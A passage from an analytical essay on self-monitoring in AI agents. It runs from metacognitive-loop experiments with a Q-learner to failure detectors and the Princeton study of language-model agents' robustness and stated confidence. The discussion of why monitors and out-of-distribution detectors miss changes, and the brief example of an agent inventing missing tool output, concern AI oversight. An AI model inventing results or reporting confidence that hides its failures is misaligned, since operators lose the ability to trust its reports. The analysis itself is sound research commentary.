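| Sophisticated | 0.567 | not given |

The best loop improves on the standard learner by 7%, and the simple loop by about 3%. These averages are modest, but the results vary widely between cases. The simple loop recovers far better than the standard learner after the change from [10, −10] to [−10, 10], which has the highest degree in the experiment, but does slightly worse after the smallest changes. A reward changes sign in half of the 22 cases, if mirror images are counted as duplicates. The loop's average advantage would rise or fall with the share of large changes in the tests.

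Anderson and colleagues report a correlation of 0.79 (p < 0.01) between the degree of a perturbation and the simple loop's score divided by the standard learner's. This adds little support for the loop, because it largely repeats the earlier experiment's finding that the standard learner's score falls as the degree rises (a correlation of −0.85). The simple loop starts again from scratch after almost every change, so its score stays about the same, and the ratio rises as the standard learner's score falls. The loop's contribution is that it performs much better than the standard learner after large changes.

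The change from [19, 21] to [21, 19] shows why the simple loop can be worse than no loop. The best move stays the same on nearly every square, so the standard learner only has to make small corrections to its table. After three unexpected rewards, the simple loop discards a table that was almost entirely right and spends a long time relearning it. The rewards did change, so this is not a false alarm, but the intervention still has negative value. The condition D × V > F × I can hold despite such cases, because V is an average over all detections.

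The simple loop is also slow to react to some large changes. When the reward in a corner turns negative, the learner rarely goes back there more than twice. The loop then has to wait for a third surprise, which may come only through a random move.

The sensitive loop reduces this delay by also tracking time and average reward, and it does better than the simple loop after large changes. But these two quantities vary even when the world stays the same. Because restarts are random, reaching a reward in a world with one worthwhile corner can take from 1 to 13 steps, not counting random moves, so a run of distant starts can look like a fall in performance. In some runs the sensitive loop went through three or four policies, although the rewards changed only once. On average it performs almost the same as the simple loop, because its losses elsewhere nearly cancel its gains after large changes.

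The two exploration versions keep what the learner knows, but exploring also lowers the score. At an exploration rate of 0.8, the learner makes the move it rates highest only about 40% of the time, counting random moves that happen to match it. Over the full 10,000 steps, both versions score below the standard learner. In the last 2,000 steps the order reverses, with steady exploration at 0.70 and the standard learner at 0.60. If those rates continued, steady exploration would make up its deficit in another 2,000 steps, though it would take somewhat longer if the standard learner also kept improving, as it probably would. Much of the overall ranking therefore depends on the decision to stop at step 20,000.

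The sophisticated loop is the only version that performs at least as well as the standard learner at every degree of perturbation. But it does worse than the sensitive loop after some large changes, because it can judge a change only from the part of the world that its policy still visits. If [10, −10] becomes [15, 35], for example, the learner continues to visit the first corner and receives 15 instead of 10. By the published rules, this surprise has a severity of 1, and three of them add up to 3. The loop therefore raises the exploration rate by only 0.3, although the other corner is now worth 35 and the change has a degree between 6 and 7 by the perturbation formula. The simple loop, which makes no assessment, discards the policy after three such surprises. This works better here because it also erases the old values that kept the learner away from the second corner.

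Anderson and colleagues suggest that the loop could respond to an anomaly with directed exploration, sending the learner to squares it has been avoiding. This would improve the assessment after an alarm, but it would not help if the only change were somewhere the learner never visits, because no expectation would fail and no alarm would occur.

### The limits of the grid tests

Rewards on the grid are deterministic. A corner gives exactly the same reward until the experimenters change it, so an unexpected reward is nearly always evidence of a real change. Suppose instead that a corner gives 0 or 20 with equal probability. The average is 10, but no single reward is 10, so a simple loop that expected exactly 10 would discard its policy after every third reward. Anderson and colleagues reply that the loop could use a statistical model of the rewards and respond only to sufficiently large deviations.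 This is the standard solution, but they did not test it. A model that tolerates noise needs more evidence to detect a change, so with noisy rewards the loop would have either more false alarms or slower detection. The grid results do not show whether the loop would still improve performance under those conditions.

A rule that delays any new response for 2,000 steps also suits runs with only one change. If the world changed every 1,500 steps, the rule would leave some changes without a response. Anderson and colleagues designed the later versions to address faults in the earlier ones, using the same 22 cases, and did not test the final design on new cases. They also report averages without the spread between runs, so the 0.001 gap between the simple and sensitive loops is not meaningful, and the 0.037 gap between the sophisticated loop and the standard learner is hard to judge.

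The experiment does not include a learner that explores at a fixed rate above 0.05 without monitoring, or one that discards its policy at regular intervals. Without these baselines, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from detecting the change and how much from simply exploring or starting over more often.

The tests may understate the loop's value, because all the learners keep learning and exploring, and even the standard one eventually adjusts. Many deployed systems can't do that, because continuous learning may cause unwanted drift and random actions may be dangerous. Anderson and colleagues argue that monitoring is especially important for such systems, since nothing else would lead them to change. The argument is sound, but they did not test a learner with learning and exploration turned off.

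### A general-purpose loop

In the early systems, the loop and the agent were built together. *Ontologies for Reasoning about Failures in AI Systems* (Schmill, Josyula and colleagues, 2007) describes one such agent, which plays the tank game Bolo. It collects gun emplacements called pillboxes by driving over them. Its plan worked for neutral pillboxes, but then the researchers made some of them hostile. These had armour and fired on the tank, and the first one destroyed it, violating the expectation that the tank would survive.

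According to Haidarian and colleagues, the loop then compared its successes with its failures and found that only pillboxes with intact armour had destroyed the tank. It had no information about which action would damage the armour, so it ranked its actions by how likely they were to work and tried them until it found that firing damaged it. The player learned this only because the game issues a new tank after each loss, whereas a satellite would not get a second attempt.

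From 2007 the group tried to separate the loop from the agent, so that one module could serve many hosts. *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems* (Schmill, Oates and colleagues, 2008) gives the fullest description. The host supplies its expectations, its sensor readings and a list of changes it can make to itself. The module contains three linked hierarchies of concepts, called ontologies, which cover indications (signs that something is wrong), the failures that could cause them, and responses. The links carry probabilities, forming a Bayesian network in which evidence about one concept changes the estimates for the others.

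The 2008 paper follows a Q-learner through an example. The learner moves onto a square where it expects a reward, and it expects one position reading to fall by 1 and the other to stay the same. Both readings behave as expected, but somebody has moved the reward. The module records the indication "reward not received", which raises the probability of two failures, a faulty sensor and an outdated model of the world. In Q-learning, a missing reward is often due to an outdated model, which points to three responses: learn faster, explore more, or reset the Q-table.

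Earlier versions mapped indications directly to responses. The group added a layer of possible failures between the two because one indication can have several causes, and some causes become plausible only when several indications occur together. For example, a missing reward alone could mean a broken sensor, which resetting the table would not repair.

The module tries the response with the lowest expected cost first, which the 2008 paper calculates as

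expected cost = cost × (1 − probability that the response works)

With invented numbers, more exploration might cost 10 and have a 0.3 probability of working, for an expected cost of 7. A reset might cost 40 and have a 0.9 probability of working, for an expected cost of 4, so the module chooses the reset. If the anomaly returns, the module lowers the reset's probability, perhaps to 0.1. The reset's expected cost rises to 36, so the module tries exploration next. Oddly, the formula gives any response that is certain to work an expected cost of zero, however high its actual cost. By 2011, Cox and Perlis's *Self-adjusting autonomous systems* described choosing the response with the highest expected utility instead, which can count a response's cost whether or not it works.

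A harder problem is deciding when a response has failed, because some repairs take time. Schmill and colleagues left this problem unsolved in 2008. The sophisticated Q-learner had handled it by waiting a fixed 2,000 steps, but a module for many hosts cannot rely on a single waiting time.

Schmill and colleagues also concede that the Q-learner is a poor demonstration of the general module, because it has so few possible failures and responses that a programmer could code them all by hand. The team therefore began building a richer test, a simulated Mars rover with seven actions and a mix of eight sensors and state variables. They could perturb it by blocking a route or making a sensor malfunction. The 2008 paper describes this set-up but gives no scores.

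Perlis and Cox (2012), in *Clashes in the Infosphere, General Intelligence, and Metacognition*, report that the group attached a prototype to real and simulated rovers, search-and-rescue robots, an air traffic control simulation and a dialogue system. They also describe simulated rescue robots with a compatible monitoring component. If these robots collided with obstacles more often than expected, the component adjusted their speed, their safe distance and the time they spent planning a path. They state that the loop improved performance in every type of system where the group had implemented it, but they give no comparative figures. The 2011 article likewise supports its claim of effectiveness by citing earlier work, including the grid experiments.

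The range of hosts is evidence that the module can connect to different systems, but only a direct comparison could show whether its general categories lead to better responses than rules written for a single system. In another 2011 paper, *Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture*, Cox, Oates and Perlis give the metacognitive loop as one of two examples of approaches to metacognition that suffer from numerous problems and a lack of detail.

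## Whether self-monitoring is necessary for perturbation tolerance

On the grid, the Q-learner without a metacognitive loop also recovered part of its performance after the rewards changed. The best loop raised the average score by only 7%. Ingel and colleagues nevertheless call self-monitoring "a fundamental requirement" for perturbation tolerance. Written out in full, their argument has three premises:

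1. To act flexibly and robustly under changing real-world conditions, an agent must be adaptable and autonomous.
2. To be adaptable, an agent must be perturbation tolerant.
3. To be perturbation tolerant, an agent must monitor itself.

If all three premises are true, no agent can act flexibly and robustly in a changing world without monitoring itself. Ingel and colleagues do not argue for them or test them. They cite one earlier work for the first and another for the other two.

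### What the cited works show

The source for the first premise is Froese and Ziemke's *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2009). Enactive theories treat cognition as something a living body does through its dealings with the world. Froese and Ziemke consider two properties necessary for intentional agency, in which things matter to the agent itself and not only to its designer. The first is constitutive autonomy, which means roughly that a system produces and maintains itself as an organism does. The second is adaptivity, which means roughly that it regulates itself to stay viable. But they credit existing robots, which have neither property in full, with behaving "in a robust and flexible manner under changing real-world conditions". They add that the missing properties may not matter from an engineering perspective.

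The roboticist Rodney Brooks has remarked that animals are considerably more robust and flexible than any artificial system, perhaps because researchers have missed some general truth about living things. This is a reason to study organisms, but it doesn't show that self-monitoring is what artificial systems lack.

Ingel and colleagues cite the 2006 paper on the metacognitive loop for the other two premises. In that paper, Anderson and colleagues claim that self-monitoring "can play an important role" in coping with perturbations. They also claim, more generally, that noting, assessing and responding to anomalies works better than ignoring problems, building in every solution at the outset, or continually modelling a large part of the world. An approach can be better than its alternatives without being necessary, and they say outright that some learners can do without the loop.

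### Why monitor the agent and not the world

Anderson and colleagues' first reason is that designers cannot foresee every change. They cite the vehicle at the fence and the lost satellite as failures of the common strategy of listing likely problems and building in solutions. A monitor also depends on foresight, because its designer has to choose the first expectations, but one expectation can cover many problems. A fence, deep mud and a broken axle would all violate the expectation that driving forward moves the vehicle forward.

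Their second reason is that the world is too large, detailed and changeable to model completely, and nobody can always know in advance which parts of it will matter. The agent is relatively small, and its performance variables are known. Monitoring performance will reveal any change in the world that affects it, and they see no reason to use resources recording other changes. They still want the agent to observe the world selectively, by checking the results of its actions and looking for more evidence after an anomaly.

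This reasoning fits a Q-learner with 256 table entries and a reward after every successful trip, but it fits other agents less well. A neural network with billions of parameters has an internal state that is hard to interpret, although its performance may still be easy to track. Performance can also be hard to observe. A hospital robot can measure how long a delivery took, but it may never detect whether the patient received the right meal.

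Anderson and colleagues' third reason is that a frozen policy will not correct itself. But a human operator could correct it, so the argument holds only if no outside help is available.

They also mention evidence from people. Patients with frontal lobe damage have trouble with a "reversal shift", in which a word they have learned to use for big things starts to refer to small things. This resembles the swap from [25, 5] to [5, 25] on the grid. The frontal lobe also appears to have a special role in metacognition. Students who are better at judging which material is difficult tend to get better results. Both findings suggest that self-monitoring helps people adjust, but frontal damage impairs other abilities too, and neither finding shows that a machine would need the same mechanism.

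### Internal error detection and the enactive position

A separate argument that self-monitoring is necessary comes from cognitive science. In *Challenges for Artificial Cognitive Systems*, Gomila and Müller (2012) set out research goals for systems that learn from experience and use what they learn flexibly to achieve their own goals. They argue that dealing with the real world requires autonomy, and that autonomy requires "internal error detection", an idea they credit to Mark Bickhard. The system has to check whether its behaviour matches its intention, and whether it is carrying out that behaviour as intended. For example, a meal robot would fail the first check if it headed for the wrong ward, and the second if it dropped the tray on the way to the right one.

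The word "internal" matters because an agent cannot adjust its next action in response to an error that only an observer can detect. This is a good reason to want self-monitoring in an agent that works alone. But Gomila and Müller state the requirement without testing it, in a paper that grew out of three workshops and deliberately keeps its references to a minimum. They also describe a different strategy as the most common in biology, in which organisms adapt rigidly to a few stable features of their environment or behave in ways that keep those features constant. Such organisms can survive many disturbances without the kind of cognition the paper discusses.

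Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, restate the enactive position for current AI. They distinguish whether an agent evaluates its own behaviour from whether it sets its own criteria for success, two questions that tend to be merged under the word "autonomy". They compare four kinds of system as follows.

| System | Does it evaluate its own behaviour? | Where do the criteria come from? |
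|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | No, it depends on correct answers from people | The dataset and its labels |
| Symbolic planning | Only by checking whether fixed conditions hold | Goals specified in advance |
| Feedback control | Yes, by its current distance from a target | A target or cost function specified in advance |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, by the consequences of its actions over time | An external reward function |

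None of the four meets the full enactive standard, under which the criteria must arise from the agent's need to maintain itself. Perturbation tolerance doesn't obviously require this, since a robot can detect that it is running late whether its timetable came from the hospital or from its own needs.

Rafiee and Sutton's more relevant point is that an enactive system could intervene and explore when its expectations fail. A system trained only on recordings of traffic lights may predict the usual sequence of colours, but it has nothing to fall back on if the light breaks. Rafiee and Sutton acknowledge that they have not yet made these ideas testable. For example, they leave open whether self-maintenance in an artificial agent should refer to its battery, its hardware or its learned competence.

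*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) reaches a similar position from engineering. It proposes a general design in which a reactive module responds to the world and a proactive module monitors the agent itself. The proactive module checks operating conditions, such as sufficient battery charge, working brakes and an up-to-date map. When a condition fails, it lists goals that could restore it, then selects one that is feasible, permitted and worth the resources it would use. The conditions also include other agents' trust. If a factory robot with a faulty sensor delivers packages to the wrong places and other agents stop trusting it, it might request a diagnostic check or offer to make test deliveries.

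Sifakis writes that reactive behaviour is enough for simple tasks but not for full autonomy. This is partly a matter of definition, because he counts looking after oneself as part of full autonomy. Monitoring is useful when, for example, a robot's surroundings may look the same whether its battery is charged or nearly empty. But a robot that returns to its charger every two hours doesn't need a battery gauge, as long as the battery reliably lasts that long.

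### Tolerance without a monitor

The claim that self-monitoring is necessary can mean that any perturbation tolerance requires it, that a frozen policy requires it to recover, or only that it is useful on balance. Ordinary Q-learners are a counterexample to the broadest version. Anderson and colleagues describe them as "already somewhat perturbation tolerant". The learners in their tests never stop learning and exploring, so changes in the world eventually affect their policies. Anderson and colleagues write that a self-monitoring loop can help such learners, but "it is not necessary".

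If tolerance requires quick recovery, the ordinary learner's slowness after large changes supports the claim that self-monitoring is necessary, but after the smallest changes this learner does slightly better than the simple loop. Each Q-learning update could also be counted as self-monitoring, but then the claim means little more than that recovery requires feedback. Even that is too strong, because a learner that discarded its policy every 10,000 steps would recover from a change without detecting it, if it had enough time to learn again.

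Invariance is a second source of counterexamples, and the grid provides one. Suppose a fixed policy, which neither learns nor tracks its rewards, always heads for the nearer of the two corners and flips a coin when both are equally far. It needs 4.52 steps per trip on average. With rewards of [25, 5], it collects an average of 15 per trip, or 3.32 per step. Swapping the rewards to [5, 25] doesn't change this, because the policy visits both corners equally often. Its 3.32 is 93% of the 3.57 that Anderson and colleagues count as ideal, and 83% of the true long-run maximum of about 3.99, which a learner can reach by also taking the 5 whenever it starts within four steps of it.

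In robust control, engineers design fixed rules that work across a range of conditions. Suppose a robot follows a line on the floor, and at each step it measures its distance from the line and steers back by that amount. If worn wheels produce only half the intended correction, an offset of 8 cm shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. If new tyres produce one and a half times the intended correction, the robot overshoots the line, but the size of the offset still halves at each step. The same rule works for both faults, and the robot does not need to detect either.

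Anderson and colleagues answer this kind of objection by pointing out that a policy that allows for future changes in advance gives up some performance in the world as it is now and depends on knowing what might change. Both points apply to the examples above. The nearest-corner policy gives up at least 7% even if the rewards never change, and with rewards of [10, −10] it would earn nothing on average. If the robot's wheels turned two and a half times as far as intended, its offset would grow from 8 cm to 12 cm and then 18 cm. The robot measures its distance from the line but does not check whether its corrections are working. A monitor that checked whether the offset was shrinking would detect the problem after one step and could make the corrections smaller.

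The reply shows that a monitor helps when a change falls outside the range the designer planned for. Within that range, a system can still tolerate changes without one. This matters for Ingel and colleagues because their experiments test whether an agent's performance holds up when its observations become noisy. That kind of tolerance is invariance, which is the least likely to require self-monitoring.

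Another objection is that monitoring performance misses new opportunities. Suppose the rewards change from [10, −10] to [10, 35]. A learner that keeps going to the first corner still earns 1.43 per step, so none of its expectations fail, although it could earn 5 per step by going to the other corner. Anderson and colleagues accept this limitation but reply that imperfect knowledge is a problem for every approach, not just theirs.

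Their definition also suggests a reply to the objection, because it counts a change as a perturbation only if the change affects performance. Whether performance is affected depends on the measure. The learner's raw reward stays the same, but its score relative to the ideal falls from 1 to less than 0.3. In either case, the objection shows that self-monitoring is not sufficient, since the agent must also explore or receive information from elsewhere to find the new reward. This leaves open whether self-monitoring is necessary.

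### The causal-model theorem

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a related necessity claim in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They show that any agent whose regret stays below a fixed bound under a sufficiently large set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. Regret is the gap between the agent's expected result and the best achievable one. A causal model describes which variables influence which others, so it can predict the effects of interventions as well as correlations. As the regret approaches zero, the approximate model approaches the true one.

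The proof shows how an observer could recover the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it costs 1 and getting wet costs 4, so the agent should carry it if the chance of rain is above 0.25. Now suppose the town closes a roof over its streets on a fraction q of days, chosen at random, and tells the agent the value of q but not which days. If the natural chance of rain is p, the chance that rain reaches the street is (1 − q)p. An observer raises q and finds that the agent stops carrying the umbrella at q = 0.5. If the agent is optimal, then

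(1 − 0.5)p = 0.25, so p = 0.5

The agent's choices have revealed the probability of rain it was relying on. If its regret may be as high as 0.1 per day, it could switch anywhere between q = 0.45 and q = 0.55, and the observer could only place p between 0.45 and 0.56. Other interventions reveal the direction of causation. The agent should ignore its barometer reading if someone moves the needle by hand, but not if the weather itself changes.

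The theorem applies only when there are many different shifts and they affect which action is best. If carrying the umbrella were no trouble, the agent could take it every day, and its choices would reveal nothing about the weather. An agent that is invariant because one policy works everywhere therefore does not need a causal model. The original result also concerns decisions like carrying an umbrella, which do not change the weather. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) with extending it to sequences of decisions whose effects pass through other variables.

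The theorem does not show that the agent monitors itself, because it treats the agent as a mapping from a known shift to a policy. The umbrella agent is told q and never has to check whether it got wet. Suppose the town announces that q is 0.8 but never closes the roof. The agent leaves its umbrella at home, expecting an average loss of 0.4 per day, but actually loses 2. Its model of the weather is accurate, but it will not react unless it also compares its losses with what it expected. The simple loop on the grid, by contrast, detects missing rewards and starts learning again, but it has no model of why they are missing.

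The set of shifts could include changes in the agent, such as a drifting sensor, and the causal model would then have to cover part of the agent too. But an agent can know how a sensor can fail without tracking whether it is failing now. The theorem also does not address how quickly an agent adapts. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who announced the result in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, list the speed of adaptation separately from its effectiveness and from the range of changes an agent can adapt to. A regret bound over many shifts measures effectiveness and range, but perturbation tolerance also requires speed.

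*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* studies a setting closer to unannounced change. The agent is not told which environment it is in and observes only its own trajectory, the record of what it has seen and done, so any information it has about the environment must be in its memory. This is still knowledge of the world, but the agent may have to infer some of it from how well its actions turned out.

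### Frozen policies and the balance of costs

The strongest case that perturbation tolerance requires self-monitoring comes from frozen policies. On the grid, the worlds [25, 5] and [5, 25] look identical until the agent reaches a corner and receives a reward, so a frozen agent that observes only its position and rewards must use its rewards to respond to a change from the first world to the second. It can do this by going to the same corner as long as its last reward was at least 10, and otherwise switching to the other corner. After the change, the agent makes one trip, averaging seven steps, to the corner that now gives 5, and then earns 3.57 per step again. The same rule works for a change from [10, −10] to [−10, 10]. The rule requires no learning, but the agent must remember which corner it is heading for.

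This rule is a small self-monitor, since it compares a reward with an expected minimum and changes the agent's course when the reward falls short. Training on varied environments could produce a similar rule inside a neural network's memory, without any component that a designer would label a monitor. Some agents that seem to recover without self-monitoring may therefore be monitoring themselves implicitly. Their behaviour alone can't show whether they are. Froese and Ziemke's principles of embodied AI include a warning that behaviour that looks clever to an observer need not come from an equally clever mechanism.

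The argument fails if the agent can observe the change directly. If a red flag always marked the better corner, a frozen policy of heading for the flag would adapt without tracking rewards. Anderson and colleagues discuss two learning methods that also monitor the environment. Wiering's method monitors the objects that are likely to change, while Tsumori and Ozawa's recalls a stored policy when a familiar environment returns. Anderson and colleagues object that Wiering's method would be hard to extend to unexpected changes. They consider Tsumori and Ozawa's method close in spirit to their own, but think an agent should monitor its own performance as well as its environment. The necessity claim therefore holds for a frozen policy only when the change is lasting, lowers performance and calls for different behaviour, the agent's other observations do not reveal it, and nobody outside steps in.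 The vehicle at the fence came close to meeting these conditions until people shut it down.

Most of the reasons in the 2006 paper support the weaker claim that self-monitoring is useful on balance. The world is large and foreseeing every problem is difficult, which makes the alternatives inefficient or unreliable, but whether a monitor is better depends on the errors it makes. Suppose relearning a policy takes away 600 points of performance, and an outdated policy loses 0.3 points per step. The world changes once in 50,000 steps, at a random time. An agent that relearns every 12,500 steps without monitoring loses 2,400 points to four rounds of relearning, and another 1,875 on average while it waits for the next round after the change, for a total of 4,275. An agent that detects the change at once loses only 600, plus another 600 for each false alarm. It does slightly better than the first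 agent if it has six false alarms, losing 4,200 points in total, but worse if it has seven, losing 4,800.

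## How well current AI agents monitor themselves

Relearning after an alarm works better than relearning on a schedule only if the alarms are accurate enough. Accurate alarms were easy to get on the grid because the Q-learner's expectation and its reward were both single numbers, and the reward never varied by chance. A neural network has no table of expectations, and its observations may be camera images or pages of text, so its designer has to choose a signal that is likely to shift when something has changed.

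### Five signals of change

A fall in reward is the most direct signal. The monitor compares recent rewards with the average it has come to expect, but it has to distinguish a bad spell from a lasting change. One standard tool, the cumulative sum test from industrial quality control, adds up the shortfalls:

S ← max(0, S + expected − observed − allowance)

The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a set limit. Suppose a meal robot usually delivers ten meals an hour, the allowance is 1 and the limit is 8. In four ordinary hours it delivers 9, 11, 8 and 10 meals, and S goes to 0, 0, 1 and 0. Then a corridor closes, and the robot delivers 7, 6, 8 and 7 meals. S climbs to 2, 5, 6 and 8, so the alarm comes after four hours. With a limit of 4, the alarm would have come after two hours, but two poor hours in a row could also set it off by chance.

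The test misses any change that doesn't affect the reward, and it can't be used without a reward. An agent that answers customers' questions, for example, may get no score when it finishes. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, note that early monitoring methods often worked on test sets but failed in operation, partly because real inputs come without the correct answers.

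Prediction error can rise before reward falls. To detect this, the agent uses a model that predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action, and a monitor raises an alarm when the prediction is further off than usual. If a robot's wheels turn but its view of the corridor stays the same, the error jumps before the robot delivers a meal late. However, some unpredictable things don't matter, such as a television in a waiting room, which will produce large errors every time the robot passes. A model that keeps learning can also come to expect a fault, as with the robot whose wheel had always dragged.

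An agent can avoid the problem with the television by measuring disagreement within an ensemble, a set of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. The networks give similar answers on familiar inputs, but training does not force them to agree on unfamiliar ones, so a wide spread of answers triggers the alarm. For a known corridor, five networks might predict travel times of 39, 40, 40, 40 and 41 seconds, and for a new one 25, 35, 40, 60 and 90. With enough experience of the television, all five predict the same average picture, so they agree even though each is wrong. But networks that share their training data can also agree on a mistake that matters. Their disagreement would not rise at once after a swap of rewards from [25, 5] to [5, 25] either, because every square on the grid looks the same as before.

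An out-of-distribution detector checks only whether an input resembles the training data. Flehmig and colleagues describe one technique, called "Lift, Map, Detect", that hides part of a camera image and uses an image generator trained on familiar scenes to fill the gap. If the result differs too much from the original, the detector raises an alarm. Another technique uses a large ready-made model of images and text to score how well an input fits a list of familiar concepts, so it needs no training on the agent's own data.

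These detectors have trouble telling harmless changes from harmful ones. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right answers stay the same, as when a hospital repaints its corridors. In a semantic shift, the right answers change, for instance because the kitchen introduces a tray that fits none of the robot's categories. According to Flehmig and colleagues, many detectors react more strongly to covariate shifts, so they produce false alarms about changes that a good agent should handle. If the kitchen changes the meaning of an existing label, the detector misses the change because the image still looks familiar.

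For language-model agents, a fifth signal is the confidence they report when an operator asks for it. The model reads the record of its own work and produces a confidence score, and a score below some threshold counts as an alarm. This signal misses any error the model cannot identify from the record.

### Robustness scores of language-model agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by a group at Princeton University, tests the robustness of language-model agents and the quality of their stated confidence. The February 2026 preprint covered 14 models. The final version covers 15 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

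The agents worked on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's questions require web searches, files or code, and people typically answer over 90% of them correctly. The agents received the 165 questions in its validation split. In τ-bench, the agent handles simulated airline customers and succeeds only if the booking database ends up in the correct state. An earlier check had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used the other 26.

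Its three robustness scores all have the same form:

robustness = min(accuracy under perturbation / normal accuracy, 1)

Fault robustness covers tool failures, such as timeouts or malformed responses. Environment robustness covers format changes that preserve the content, such as writing a departure time of 14:00:00 as 2:00 PM. Prompt robustness covers rewordings of the task. The group had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.

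These scores measure invariance across a set of tasks, but an agent can also earn them by recovering from failures within a task. If a search fails and the agent repeats it successfully, the score is the same as if the first search had worked. Because scores are capped at 1, an agent gets no extra credit when its accuracy rises under perturbation.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website with the final scores, combines results from both sets of tasks. For fault robustness, 12 of the 15 agents score at least 0.95, and the lowest score is 0.81. Environment robustness ranges from 0.82 to 1.00. Prompt robustness is mostly lower, ranging from 0.76 to 0.96, and nine agents score below 0.90. The Princeton group calls this counterintuitive because the agents handle genuine technical failures but have trouble when a prompt is reworded.

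The way the group injects faults may explain much of the difference. Its program selects 20% of tool calls for a fault. The paper describes what follows as the agent's attempts to recover, but in the published pseudocode the program itself repeats the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent receives a fault only if all three attempts fail:

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

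About one call in 48 therefore returns a fault to the agent. In a task with ten calls, the chance of at least one such fault is 19%, compared with 89% without the automatic repeats.

Most of the faults are also easy to detect, because 90% are timeouts, server errors, rate limits or refused connections, which all produce explicit errors. Incomplete data, which an agent could mistake for a full answer, accounts for 5% of faults, or about one call in 1,000. High fault scores are therefore weak evidence that agents detect faulty tool output that looks normal.

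The τ-bench scores also rest on few cases. On that benchmark, GPT-5.5 has an environment robustness of 0.919 and Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, has 0.938. The published figures are consistent with 78 runs, or three per task, although the paper's protocol specifies five per task. If there were 78 runs, the format changes reduced GPT-5.5's successes from 62 to 57 and Claude 3 Haiku's from 16 to 15. Claude 3 Haiku's slightly higher score therefore reflects a single lost success, and the model still failed most of its tasks.

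The study's main conclusion is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Overall reliability is the average of consistency over repeated runs, predictability and robustness. Part of the contrast comes from this scoring, because even the least accurate agent has a robustness of 0.92, so a third of the overall score has little room to rise.

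### Can agents predict their own failures?

After each model finished a task, the Princeton group asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The model received the full record of its work and questions to consider, such as whether it had encountered any errors. If its reply contained no usable number, the group estimated one from the count of errors during the task. The group chose to ask models for their confidence because ordinary users can't inspect the internal workings of commercial models, and because training a separate predictor requires labelled examples.

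The ratings produce three scores. Calibration measures whether confidence matches the success rate, so that tasks rated at 80% succeed about 80% of the time. The group sorts the tasks into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and subtracts the weighted average gap from 1. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, and guessing would give 0.5. The third score, based on the Brier score from forecasting, combines both:

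score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence as a fraction, and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The study uses this as its overall measure of predictability.

The combined score can be a misleading measure of self-monitoring. Suppose two agents each complete eight of ten tasks. Agent A states 80% confidence every time, so its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't distinguish failures from successes. Agent B states 60% for each success and 50% for each failure. Its calibration is only 0.58, but flagging every task with confidence below 55% would catch both failures without a false alarm. Agent A still gets the higher combined score, 0.84 compared with 0.82 for Agent B.

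A fairer test is whether an agent's ratings score higher than always giving its average success rate, p, as the rating. That constant rating would score 1 − p(1 − p). The table adds this baseline to the τ-bench results in Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Model | Success rate | Calibration | Discrimination | Combined score | Constant baseline |
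|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.890 | 0.720 | 0.844 | 0.837 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.728 | 0.567 | 0.695 | 0.761 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.329 | 0.411 | 0.380 | 0.837 |

GPT-5.5 scores only slightly better than an agent that always reported its own average success rate as its confidence. GPT-5.2 scores worse than an agent that always reported 50% confidence, which would score 0.75. Claude 3 Haiku completed about a fifth of its tasks, and its calibration implies an average confidence near 88%. The success-rate baseline has somewhat of an advantage, because an agent in a new setting doesn't have its success rate in advance. Even so, the newest of these models improve on the oldest mostly in their general level of confidence, and much less in identifying which tasks they failed.

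Discrimination is also hard to measure on 26 tasks. If GPT-5.5's score of 0.720 comes from 78 independent runs, its standard error is about 0.07, and repeated runs of the same task are not fully independent. The paper's formula also gives no credit when a success and a failure have the same rating, whereas the usual version gives half. If the group's software follows the printed formula, a model that often repeats the same round number could score below 0.5 without rating its failures higher than its successes.

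GAIA has more tasks and gives a better result for at least one agent. The top-ranked agent on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA answers 68.5% of the questions correctly, with a calibration of 0.97 and a discrimination of 0.80. Its combined score is 0.84, compared with 0.78 for the constant rating, so its ratings contain information about which questions it answered correctly.

The Princeton group finds that calibration has improved noticeably across all the models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. The paper is not entirely consistent on this, since one figure caption describes the ratings on τ-bench as no better than random for most models. On the tracker, the most accurate agent completes 80.0% of its tasks but has a discrimination of only 0.54. An operator who had a person check the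 work this agent rated lowest would be little better at finding failures than one who chose work to check at random.

The scores also allow a rough test of whether agents that assess themselves better also tolerate perturbations better. Across the tracker's 15 agents, the correlation between discrimination and overall robustness is about −0.02. The correlation between the combined predictability score and overall robustness is about 0.29, which is weak for a sample of 15. These results don't rule out a benefit from self-monitoring, because most robustness scores are close to the maximum and the models gave their ratings after the work was over, when they could no longer act on them.

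### Detecting an error and repairing it

Self-monitoring improves an agent's performance only if the agent responds usefully to the errors it detects. In one of the Princeton group's examples, a research assistant's search returns a "service unavailable" message. A robust agent recognizes a temporary fault, tries again, switches to another search engine if necessary, and mentions the missing source in its report. A brittle agent treats the message as proof that there are no results, or invents the missing content. The brittle agent has failed to detect the error, but an agent could also detect it and then give up.

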